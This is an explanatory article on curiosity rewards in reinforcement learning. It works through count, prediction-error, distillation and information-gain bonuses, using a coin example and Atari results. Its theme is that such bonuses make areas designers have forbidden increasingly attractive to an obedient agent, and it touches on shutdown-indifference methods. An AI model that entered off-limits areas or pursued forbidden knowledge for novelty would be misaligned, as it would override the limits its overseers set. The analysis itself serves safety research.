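# Curiosity rewards in AI and forbidden areas of knowledge

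## What a curiosity reward is and what a no-go area is

A curiosity reward is a score that an artificial agent earns for encountering or learning something new, whether or not it helps with the task its designers set. Researchers have used these rewards since about 1990 in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. They use them mainly on problems where the agent succeeds too rarely to learn from success alone. A no-go area is a set of states, actions or questions that the designers put off limits to the agent. For example, a laboratory might put a room, a procedure or a whole line of research off limits.

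Curiosity rewards tend to draw an agent toward no-go areas, because they are usually highest where the agent knows least, and an agent that has respected a ban tends to know very little about the forbidden area. The strength of this pull depends on whether the reward is for wrong predictions, visits to rarely seen states, information gained, progress in learning, or new means of control.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

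Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (say, the readings of a laboratory robot's sensors) and chooses an action, such as moving an arm or opening a valve. The action may change the state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen, and learning means adjusting the policy so that more reward comes in. What counts is the long run. The agent maximises its expected return, for which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula:

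$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to another, as Yu and colleagues note, but the designers have to write the reward. Announcing a ban therefore has no effect on a learner of this basic kind. The designers have to build the ban into the reward, the list of available actions or the environment, for example as a locked door.

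The loop also works the same way whether the reward is for finishing a task or for seeing something new. Barto (2012) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that this makes curiosity easy to add, because designers only need a way to compute the reward for novelty.

### Why designers add a bonus

The extrinsic reward is the score for the task, and it is often zero nearly all the time. For example, a robot chemist might earn 1 when the finished compound passes a purity test and 0 at every other moment. If the synthesis takes six steps with ten choices each, a robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and the failures all look alike because each one earns zero.

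Designers deal with this by adding an intrinsic reward, a score computed from the agent's own learning or experience, which pays something on the way to a success that may be a long way off. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual sum:

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

The extrinsic reward at time $t$ is $r_t^{e}$, the intrinsic reward (also called the "bonus") is $r_t^{i}$, and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. Yu and colleagues instead weight the two rewards by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so raising the weight on curiosity lowers the weight on the task.

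The weight $\beta$ can determine whether the agent enters a closed area. Suppose a plan that stays on permitted ground earns 1.0 in task reward and 0.1 in bonus, while a plan that cuts through a closed area earns 0.8 and 0.9. The agent takes the permitted plan when $\beta$ is below 0.25 and the closed one when it is above, even though the ban is the same in both cases. Designers typically fix the weight by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even though it can strongly affect learning and the right value may differ between tasks, stages of training and individual states. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same problem with how the weight changes over time and uses evolutionary search to look for a schedule. Neither problem is about safety, but designers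 who tune the weight for fast learning also unintentionally set how much task reward the agent will give up for the bonus in a closed area.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the sum can also stand for a constrained problem, in which the agent collects as much task reward as possible provided that the total bonus reaches some minimum. On that reading, the designers have set a quota of exploration and left open where the agent fills it. The agent can fill it in an unexplored area while giving up little task reward.

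### From psychology to the first curious machines

The idea came from animal experiments. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists explained behaviour by drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and thought that animals explored only because exploring had led to food or safety before. Barto describes findings that contradicted this. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. The grid experiment is of interest here because the rats accepted a penalty to reach something unknown.

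According to *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne identified four main factors that make something worth exploring: novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity. In his account, a thing is less novel the more often and more recently an animal has encountered it, and the more closely it resembles things the animal already knows. He also held that too little stimulation produces boredom and too much produces aversion or withdrawal, so a moderately strange thing attracts more than an utterly strange one. Many machine versions of curiosity kept the attraction to novelty but dropped the aversion to too much of it. A bonus for rarely visited states, for instance, is highest for a state the agent has never visited.

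Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then working in Munich, turned curiosity into a program. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, gave the agent a world model, a module that predicts what the agent will observe next, and rewarded the agent whenever the prediction and the observation disagreed. As the model improves, the disagreements shrink and so does the reward, and the agent moves on; Schmidhuber described it as "bored". (The work itself goes back a little further: Schmidhuber (2010) dates this first system to 1990.)

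The weakness of rewarding errors is that some things stay unpredictable however long a program observes them, so the reward for them never stops. A second paper from the same year, Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), therefore defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and rewarded improvement in the predictions. The program added this reward to any external reward, as in the sum above with a weight of one. Schmidhuber tested it in an artificial world of 100 states with partly random and partly regular reactions. Its error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because it concentrated on the states where it could learn something.

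That world was small, and no state in it was dangerous or off limits. The omission was deliberate. Looking back in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber assumed that building a world model is good and set aside "the possibility that 'curiosity may kill the cat.'"

### Bonuses in training and bonuses in use

Designers can pay the bonus only while the agent trains, or let it go on earning the bonus once it is at work.

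In the training-only arrangement, the agent receives the bonus while its policy is still changing, and the policy is then frozen and put to use. The frozen agent earns nothing for novelty but may still have habits it learned from the bonus. Caron and colleagues explain that a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, so a bonus that persists through training can bias the final policy away from the best policy for the task itself. They want bonuses that fade to zero as the agent comes to understand its surroundings. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, draw a related distinction between the exploration policy, which chooses actions during learning, and the optimal policy for the problem, and note that the two generally differ. For a no-go area, the main risk in this arrangement lies in the training itself, if it takes place in a real laboratory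 rather than a simulation.

An agent that still receives the curiosity bonus after deployment always has a reason to explore unfamiliar areas. This arrangement is natural for a research agent, whose job is to find things out and which may never stop learning. For example, it could score every candidate plan by task reward plus expected novelty each time it plans.

Fading the curiosity bonus does not always make closed areas less attractive. If designers lower the weight $\beta$ on a fixed schedule, the bonus falls everywhere at once, including in closed areas. If the bonus instead falls with familiarity, it falls only where the agent has been or where its experience elsewhere lets it predict what is there. After an agent has kept out of a closed area for a year, the bonus may have almost vanished in every permitted area but remain at its original value in the closed one. The longer the agent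 obeys the ban, the more attractive the closed area becomes relative to permitted ones.

### Forbidden states, actions and questions

Consider a virology laboratory in which robots and software agents do much of the work. Its management could close things off in three ways.

- A forbidden state is a situation that the agent must not be in, for example inside the containment room where live samples are stored.
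- A forbidden action is something that the agent must not do, wherever it is and whatever the purpose, for example ordering synthetic DNA without a person's signature.
- A forbidden question is something that the agent must not find out, for example which mutations would let a bird virus spread easily between mammals.

States and actions are already part of the reinforcement-learning loop, so designers can in principle list the closed ones and check whether the agent touched them. Questions are harder to close off because they aren't tied to particular states or actions. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) builds on Berlyne's distinction between exploring to learn some particular thing and exploring to relieve boredom, and treats specific curiosity as the wish to fill in a known unknown. Many different observations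 can fill it in. Someone who wants to know how a novel's mystery came about can read on or ask a friend who has finished the book. Likewise, an experiment in the containment room, a simulation, a search through published sequences or a conversation with a colleague could answer the virus question, so closing one route leaves the others open.

Staying out of an area is therefore different from not learning what is in it. A statistician on a blinded drug trial, where nobody is supposed to know which patients received the drug, may never open the sealed list and still work out who received it from a telltale side effect. A cleaning robot with its recording switched off can cross the containment room every night and learn nothing about the samples. If the designers banned the area to prevent contamination, they care about entry, but if they fear that somebody could misuse the answer, it hardly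 matters how it was learned. Curiosity rewards differ in the same way, since a bonus for rare visits rewards the robot the first time it crosses the room and a bonus for information rewards the statistician.

### Attraction, indifference and aversion

An agent's attitude to a no-go area shows in how much task reward it would give up to enter or avoid it. If two plans earn the same task reward and only one touches the area, an attracted agent prefers that one, and would still choose it if it earned somewhat less. An averse agent would give up some task reward to stay out. An indifferent agent neither seeks nor avoids the area and chooses between plans on other grounds. In the earlier example with $\beta$, the closed plan earned 0.2 less task reward, so an agent that chose it for the bonus was attracted to the area.

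An agent that is indifferent to a no-go area has no extra reason to enter it, but it will still go through if that is the shortest way to a permitted goal. Its staying out therefore doesn't show that it is obeying a rule. Designers who want the agent to stay out even when that makes its task harder also need to give it an aversion to the area or lock it out.

Some existing methods deliberately make an agent indifferent, but they concern its influence on the world rather than its curiosity. *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, a method for agents that a person may need to shut down. The agent looks for the policy that does best over a fixed mixture of worlds with and without a shutdown instruction, ignoring any effect its actions have on the odds of receiving one. It therefore prepares for the instruction but has no incentive to provoke or prevent it. *Path-Specific Objectives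 for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) does something similar for a "delicate" part of the world. In its toy problem, a person stands on a short path by a river, and an ordinary optimal agent pushes them into the water to take that path. When the designers score the agent's actions as if the person's position stayed fixed, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way round. Both methods stop an agent from gaining by changing something, but a curious agent gains by finding something out, so it could leave the person where they are and still have just as much incentive to look.

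### Four coins

A small example lets us compare rewards numerically. A research agent has four topics, A, B, C and F. Each topic is a coin whose bias (its chance of landing heads) the agent does not know, and each flip is one experiment on that topic. At the start, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the coins are independent. The agent has flipped A, B and C 100 times each and got 90 heads from each. F is forbidden, and nobody has ever flipped it.

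If the agent starts by treating every bias as equally likely, its estimate of a coin's chance of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. For A, B and C that is 91/102, or about 0.89. For F it is 1/2, which here only reflects the agent's lack of data. One more flip of A would change the estimate for A to 0.893 after heads or 0.883 after tails, while one flip of F would change the estimate for F to 2/3 or 1/3.

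Coins A, B and C can still surprise, because a coin that lands heads nine times in ten also lands tails one time in ten, however often it is flipped. But there is little left to learn about them. The outcome of flipping F is uncertain too, but its odds are also unknown.

Problems like this, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, are called multi-armed bandits. Lopes and Montesano describe scoring the player either by the reward it collects along the way or by a test after a learning period, when it has to name the best option or the value of every option. A research agent resembles the player who must report every value, including the value of F unless someone excludes it.

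The agent is forbidden to flip F and forbidden to learn its bias. Because the coins are independent, an agent that never flips F, and never hears from anyone who has, learns nothing about its bias, so the two bans have the same effect. Real laboratories are rarely this simple. If F's bias were related to A's, every permitted flip of A would reveal a little about F. When the coins are independent, though, we can judge a curiosity reward by how much it gives for the next flip of A, B or C and how much it gives for the next flip of F.

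## Prediction-error and novelty bonuses

Designers can reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar states with a novelty bonus, based on how often it has visited a state, or a prediction-error bonus, based on how badly it predicts what it finds there. Both bonuses usually shrink as the agent gains experience, and neither depends on whether the agent had permission to gain it.

### Counting visits

With a count bonus, the agent earns a reward each time it enters a state, and the reward shrinks with the number of visits:

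$$r^{i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, including the present visit. In the four-coin example, each topic counts as one state. The first flip of F would earn $1/\sqrt{1} = 1$, and the next flip of A, its 101st, would earn $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. If the bonus has weight $\beta$, the agent would give up as much as $0.9\beta$ of task reward to flip F once instead of A. F's bonus would fall to the level of the permitted topics after about 100 flips.

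The square root comes from statistics. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain that an agent's uncertainty about the rewards and consequences of an action shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, much as a pollster has to interview four times as many people to halve the margin of error. They cite a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds a bonus of this size to the estimated value of every action and has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus that falls as fast as $1/N$ can't give this kind of guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too soon. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent going back to every option it knows little about, and the algorithm makes no exception for forbidden options.

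Plain counting fails when the agent sees the world through a camera or a screen, because almost no image ever recurs exactly and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is given the screens so far, and compared its estimate before seeing a screen ($\rho$) with its estimate after seeing that screen once more ($\rho'$):

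$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more look at a screen raises its estimated probability from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1, because a single look changed the estimate a lot. If the estimate rises only to 1.0099%, the pseudo-count is 100. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a pseudo-count of zero, about 0.05 for one and about 0.005 for a hundred. A screen unlike anything the agent had seen therefore earned a bonus about ten times as large as a screen it had seen once.

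A place's pseudo-count can also rise when the agent sees similar places. In a test on the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side rose slightly while the chicken only waited at the start, because the two kinds of screen look partly alike. A containment room that resembles an ordinary laboratory could likewise lose some of its bonus before the agent enters it.

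### Predicting the consequences of an action

Schmidhuber's first curious program rewarded wrong predictions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, adapted the idea to agents that see only images. An agent that earns a bonus for mispredicting each pixel could watch leaves in a breeze forever, since nobody can predict where every leaf will be. Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, makes predictions only about things that matter for the agent's own actions. It works in four steps:

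1. An encoder turns the screen before an action and the screen after it into two lists of 288 numbers, the features $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. The encoder learns along with it, so the features come to hold whatever helps to identify the action and have no reason to hold anything else.
3. A forward model takes the earlier features and the action and predicts the later features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
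4. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, times a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$r^{i}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3-D maze of nine rooms based on the video game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 only for finding a vest. When it started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, a standard learning algorithm without curiosity failed, while the curious agent learned quickly. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs (presumably two of the three runs per method), while a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. When they filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the curious agent still got a perfect score from 270 steps, but the pixel version struggled.

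This filter is little help with a no-go area, though. It removes things that the agent cannot affect and that cannot affect the agent, such as the leaves, but a closed laboratory is full of valves, samples and instruments that the agent could affect if it got in.

### Agents with nothing but curiosity

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents could learn anything useful from the bonus alone. They ran curious agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and a few simulated robots. The agents did not receive the game score. The researchers also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can do well just by trying to stay alive.

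Agents that used Pathak's learned features collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. A simpler variant, which took its features from a network with random, untrained weights, beat the random agent in 70%. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than the random one. In Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels when trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

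Burda and colleagues suspect that the good results came partly from game design, since designers lay out levels so that a player who keeps finding new things also makes progress. Laboratories aren't laid out this way, and the room least familiar to a robot may be one it should never enter. The study is good evidence that a curiosity bonus can drive complicated behaviour without any task reward, but weak evidence that the behaviour will be what designers want outside games.

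### The noisy television

The large-scale study defined the bonus as *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent's model assigned to what happened. (The squared distance above is equivalent if the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.) The agent gives heads on A a probability of 91/102, so heads earns 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and tails earns 2.23. The average, weighted by their probabilities, is about 0.34. For F, both outcomes have probability 1/2, so the expected surprisal is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

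F still earns the most, but only about twice as much as a permitted topic, compared with ten times as much under the count bonus. The gap is smaller because surprise comes both from not knowing the odds and from chance itself. If a fifth coin, G, were permitted, fair and already flipped a million times, there would be nothing left to learn about it, but its next flip would have the same expected surprise as the first flip of F. If F also turned out to be fair, its bonus would never fall.

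Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent settles in front of a television showing static. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Burda and colleagues tested the problem in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal in the farthest one. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, and one with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a TV to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long enough training. Pathak's learned features could leave out the noise in the white-noise test because the agent had no control over it, but they didn't prevent the problem here because the agent's own actions changed the channel.

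### Random network distillation

The same group's next method kept prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network $f$ whose weights they set at random and never change. For any screen $x$ it outputs a list of numbers, which mean nothing in particular. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the screens that the agent visits and learns to copy the output of the first. The bonus is the disagreement between them:

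$$r^{i} = \big\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The copy is less accurate on screens unlike those it has trained on, so the bonus is larger there. Burda and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the copy mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit mixed in, and its error on new pictures of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

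The random network has the advantage of always giving the same output for the same screen. The copy has the same architecture, so in principle it can learn to match the random network exactly. OpenAI's post therefore calls the method immune to the noisy-TV problem. That is a slight overstatement, since a television with an endless supply of really different pictures would keep producing unfamiliar screens until the copy could match the random network on all of them.

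For the coins, random network distillation behaves much more like the count bonus than like a surprise bonus. Heads and tails on G would both be familiar and earn almost nothing, while either result on F would be new. An agent rewarded for surprise might waste its time on G and leave F alone. Solving the noisy-TV problem removes the distraction of G and leaves F with the highest bonus.

Burda and colleagues tried the method on six Atari games in which points are hard to find by chance. The best known is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player hunts for keys and treasure through rooms full of traps. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus and with a bonus for mispredicting the next screen. The final mean scores were:

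| Game | No bonus | Next-screen prediction | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In 2016, Bellemare's agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The best agents with random network distillation often found 22, and one run found all 24 and finished the level with 17,500 points. The agent that predicted the next screen did so badly because it had its own version of the noisy TV problem. The researchers had set the controls to repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, so an agent at the edge of a room could not tell whether one more step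 would take it into the next room. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

### Rescaling the bonus

The raw disagreement between the two networks varies a lot from game to game and shrinks during training, so it is hard to choose one weight that works throughout. Burda and colleagues therefore divide each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are discounted sums of future bonuses.

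Dividing the bonus by the standard deviation of the returns can make the bonus for a closed area grow during training. Suppose the raw bonus there stays at 2 because the agent never goes in. Early in training, when everything is new and the returns vary widely, the standard deviation might be 4, so the rescaled bonus is 0.5. Once the agent knows the permitted areas well, the standard deviation might be 0.4, so the rescaled bonus is 5. The closed area is no more novel than before, but its bonus is now ten times larger relative to the task reward, and a fixed penalty that was large enough at the start may no longer be. The bonus grows more slowly if the standard deviation is estimated over the whole of training rather than over recent experience. In the Atari experiments, the researchers clipped the game's own rewards to between −1 and 1 but put no upper limit on the bonus.

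Other designers cap the bonus. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021), which comes from a field with real hazards, applies random network distillation to graphs that represent molecules. Its method subtracts the running average of the prediction error, divides by the running standard deviation and clips the result at a fixed value in both directions. The clip limits the bonus for even the strangest molecule. Subtracting the average makes the bonus negative for molecules that are more familiar than usual, so the agent loses reward by staying with them.

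### What a ban does to the bonus

*Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) describes curiosity as "by definition a consumable resource", and an obedient agent uses it up everywhere except in the closed area. The ban itself does not raise F's count bonus, since A would also have earned 1 before its first flip. But if the agent goes on to flip A, B and C 10,000 times each, their bonuses fall to 0.01 while F's stays at 1, so F's bonus grows from ten times theirs to a hundred times.

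With counts over separate states, the bonus for a state falls only when the agent visits that state. A learned bonus can also fall when the agent visits similar states, as in the Freeway test. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) treats this as a defect of random network distillation, because the network trained to copy the random one eventually generalises so well that the bonus disappears. The same effect would make a forbidden area less attractive if it looked enough like permitted ones.

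A ban can even restore a bonus that has already fallen, if the bonus depends only on recent experience. Justesen and Risi (2018), in *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events*, rewarded agents in Doom for 26 kinds of event, such as picking up a particular weapon. The reward for an event was one divided by its average number of occurrences per game over the last 100 games, up to a maximum of 100. An event that happens once a game has a reward of 1. If the designers then forbid it and the agent obeys for 100 games, the average drops to zero and the reward rises to 100.

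These bonuses are all computed when the agent arrives in a state, so an agent that learns only from rewards it has already received has no direct reason to head for a place it has never been. Pathak's agent in Super Mario Bros. got more than 30% of the way through the first level on curiosity alone, then kept falling into a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Pathak and colleagues explain that nothing in its experience indicated that there was a world beyond the pit. For this kind of learner, a locked door that has never opened is an effective barrier, but a door that the agent can open slightly is worse. Burda and colleagues describe these temporary rewards as stepping stones to nearby unfamiliar states, so each small step over the boundary would earn a bonus and lead to the next.

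An agent that plans ahead can assign a high value to a closed area before taking any step towards it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) mentions one planning method, Plan2Explore, which uses a world model to target states that the model is very uncertain about.

### Skulls and laser gates

In the distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues also observed behaviour that seems to bear directly on forbidden areas. Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often settled into "interacting with potentially dangerous objects". In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, and attribute it to dangerous states being hard to reach and therefore rarer than safer ones in the agent's past experience.

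If that is right, the agent was drawn to the skull for the same reason it would be drawn to coin F. But the evidence is limited. It comes from watching the agents play, and Burda and colleagues say only that the behaviour "might be related" to rarity. They don't report how long the agents stayed near hazards or compare hazards with equally rare but harmless objects. The closest thing to a measurement is a plot of the bonus over one game, where they match four of the spikes to losing a life and eight to narrowly escaping an enemy.

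Other explanations are possible. A moving skull and a jumping agent can produce many slightly different screens, and the copying network may need a long time to learn them all whether or not the skull is deadly. The researchers also deliberately made death less of a deterrent by letting the expected bonus continue past "game over". They argued that an agent that expected no more novelty after a death might become too cautious to try a tricky jump towards a secret room.

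Other results from the same line of work seem to point the other way. In the large-scale study, the agents tended to avoid dying, because a death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. Pathak's agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so. The two sets of findings are compatible if the agent seeks the unfamiliar screens near a hazard and avoids the familiar ones that follow a death. On that account, the agent is not drawn to danger itself and would avoid a hazard whenever the consequences were familiar.

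Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, separate rarity from damage more deliberately. They train a function that tends to increase over time while an agent acts at random, for example as broken vases accumulate. Steps that raise the function are hard to undo, and the agent can be penalized for them. Steps that lower it lead to states that are difficult to reach by chance, and these earn a curiosity reward. Such an agent gains nothing by breaking a vase, but it could still gain by getting into a closed room that it would rarely enter by chance.

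The skulls illustrate how a rarity bonus could favour hazardous places, but they are weak evidence for much more than that, because nobody had forbidden the agent to go near them and it had met them many times. The reason to expect a closed area to attract an agent with this bonus is the formula, which gives a high value to anything the copying network hasn't learned.

### After Montezuma's Revenge

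The enthusiasm of 2018 soon faded. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) pointed out that researchers had been changing the bonus and the learning algorithm at the same time. They kept the algorithm fixed, using a strong one called Rainbow, and changed only the bonus. The recently developed bonuses gave no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On games where exploration is easy, bonuses sometimes did worse than the old method of occasionally taking a random action. This suggests that some of the earlier progress came from the rest of the set-up, and that designers with an easy task may lose nothing by leaving the bonus out. If they keep it, the agent still earns the same bonus for exploring a forbidden area.

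Burda and colleagues had already noted that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but fails at long plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for using them earlier, and the agent only rarely found that strategy. Agents like these were partly kept out of closed areas that take a long plan to reach because they couldn't plan far ahead, but that protection becomes less reliable as agents get better at planning.

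Researchers have continued to fix problems with the method. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed output of the random network with samples from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent and allow a rigorous analysis of how it shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states. The idea has also spread beyond games. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists intrinsic motivation among the ways to make language models explore during training.

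## Information gain and the knowledge-seeking agent

Information gain measures how much an agent learns from an observation, which is how far the observation moves it from its prior (the probabilities it gave its hypotheses beforehand) to its posterior (the probabilities it gives them afterwards). Count bonuses and prediction-error bonuses instead reward rare visits and wrong forecasts, which often accompany learning but can occur without it. Television static earns no information gain, however surprising it is, because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs. But information gain favors an unexplored forbidden area over permitted ones even more strongly than a count bonus does.

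Information gain is also the basis of the main theory of ideally curious agents. Some people have argued that such agents would be unusually safe.

### Measuring what an observation teaches

Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid e)\,\ln\frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

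Here $\nu$ stands for a hypothesis about the environment, $w(\nu)$ is its probability before the observation $e$, and $w(\nu \mid e)$ is its probability afterwards. The result is never negative, and it is zero if the observation changes none of the probabilities.

Suppose the agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and thinks the two equally likely. Tails proves that the coin is fair and gives a reward of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Heads only raises the probability of a two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, and gives a reward of about 0.06 nats.

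An agent that is deciding what to do doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it averages the gain over the possible observations, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. This average has a useful second form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = H(\xi) - \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,H(\nu)$$

$H$ is entropy, or expected surprisal, and $\xi$ is the agent's overall forecast, the average of its hypotheses' predictions. The expected information gain is therefore the surprise the agent expects now minus the surprise it would still expect, due to chance, if it knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is the expected surprise due to the agent's ignorance.

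*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), a survey of idealised learning agents, defines the gain slightly differently, as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two versions agree on average but can differ for a single observation. If coin A, which has landed heads 90 times out of 100, now lands tails, the agent becomes a little less sure of the coin's bias. The entropy version then gives a small negative value, while the divergence is positive because the agent's beliefs have changed.

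### The coins again

Before the first flip of F, the agent gives every bias the same probability. Either result would change its beliefs by $\ln 2 - 1/2$, or about 0.193 nats. On the permitted coin A, heads would earn 0.0006 nats and tails 0.040, for an expected reward of about 0.005. The expected reward for the next flip of F is therefore about 40 times as high as for the next flip of A.

Coin G, the fair coin that the agent has already flipped a million times, shows what information gain leaves out:

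| Coin | Expected surprisal | Part due to chance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.005 |
| F | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| G | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.000 |

F's lead over A is also larger than the tenfold lead under the count bonus, because the gain from flipping a coin falls roughly as $1/(2n)$ after $n$ flips, while the count bonus falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the agent obeys the ban and flips A, B and C 10,000 times each, F's next flip will be worth nearly 4,000 times as much as one of theirs, compared with 100 times under the count bonus.

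These ratios overstate how strongly an agent that plans further ahead would prefer F, since F would also become familiar. The first 100 flips of F would earn about 1.9 nats and the next 100 flips of A about 0.34, so over that stretch F is worth five to six times as much as A, which is still a strong reason to choose it.

Exact calculations like these need a list of hypotheses short or regular enough to update by Bayes's rule. In 2016, Houthooft and colleagues introduced a practical approximation called VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration). The agent predicts its environment with a neural network, keeping a bell curve of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. After each step it updates the curves and earns a bonus proportional to the divergence between the new curves and the old ones. Like the bonuses in the previous section, this one is earned only on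 arrival, whereas an agent that computes the expected gain in advance has a reason to head for a room it has never entered.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

To study an agent whose only goal is information, the French computer scientist Laurent Orseau began with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs a higher prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI explores too little to correct a biased prior because it values the present more than the future.

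Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, also objected that AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its tasks through rewards. He proposed an agent with no teacher, whose only goal is to explore its world completely and optimally. This goal conflicts directly with a ban, because an agent that stays out of one area hasn't explored its world completely.

Orseau's first agent is an entropy seeker. Its reward is the surprisal of what it observes or, in a variant, the negative probability. As Aslanides and colleagues explain, this works if the environment is deterministic. An observation can then be improbable only because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so every surprise rules some hypotheses out. If the environment involves chance, the agent may mistake noise for knowledge. Orseau acknowledged in an interview that the agent might stare at a detuned TV forever (Muehlhauser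 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

With 100 flips, an entropy seeker would expect about 69 nats of surprise from G and about 52 from F. It would therefore leave the forbidden coin alone as long as a noisy enough alternative was available.

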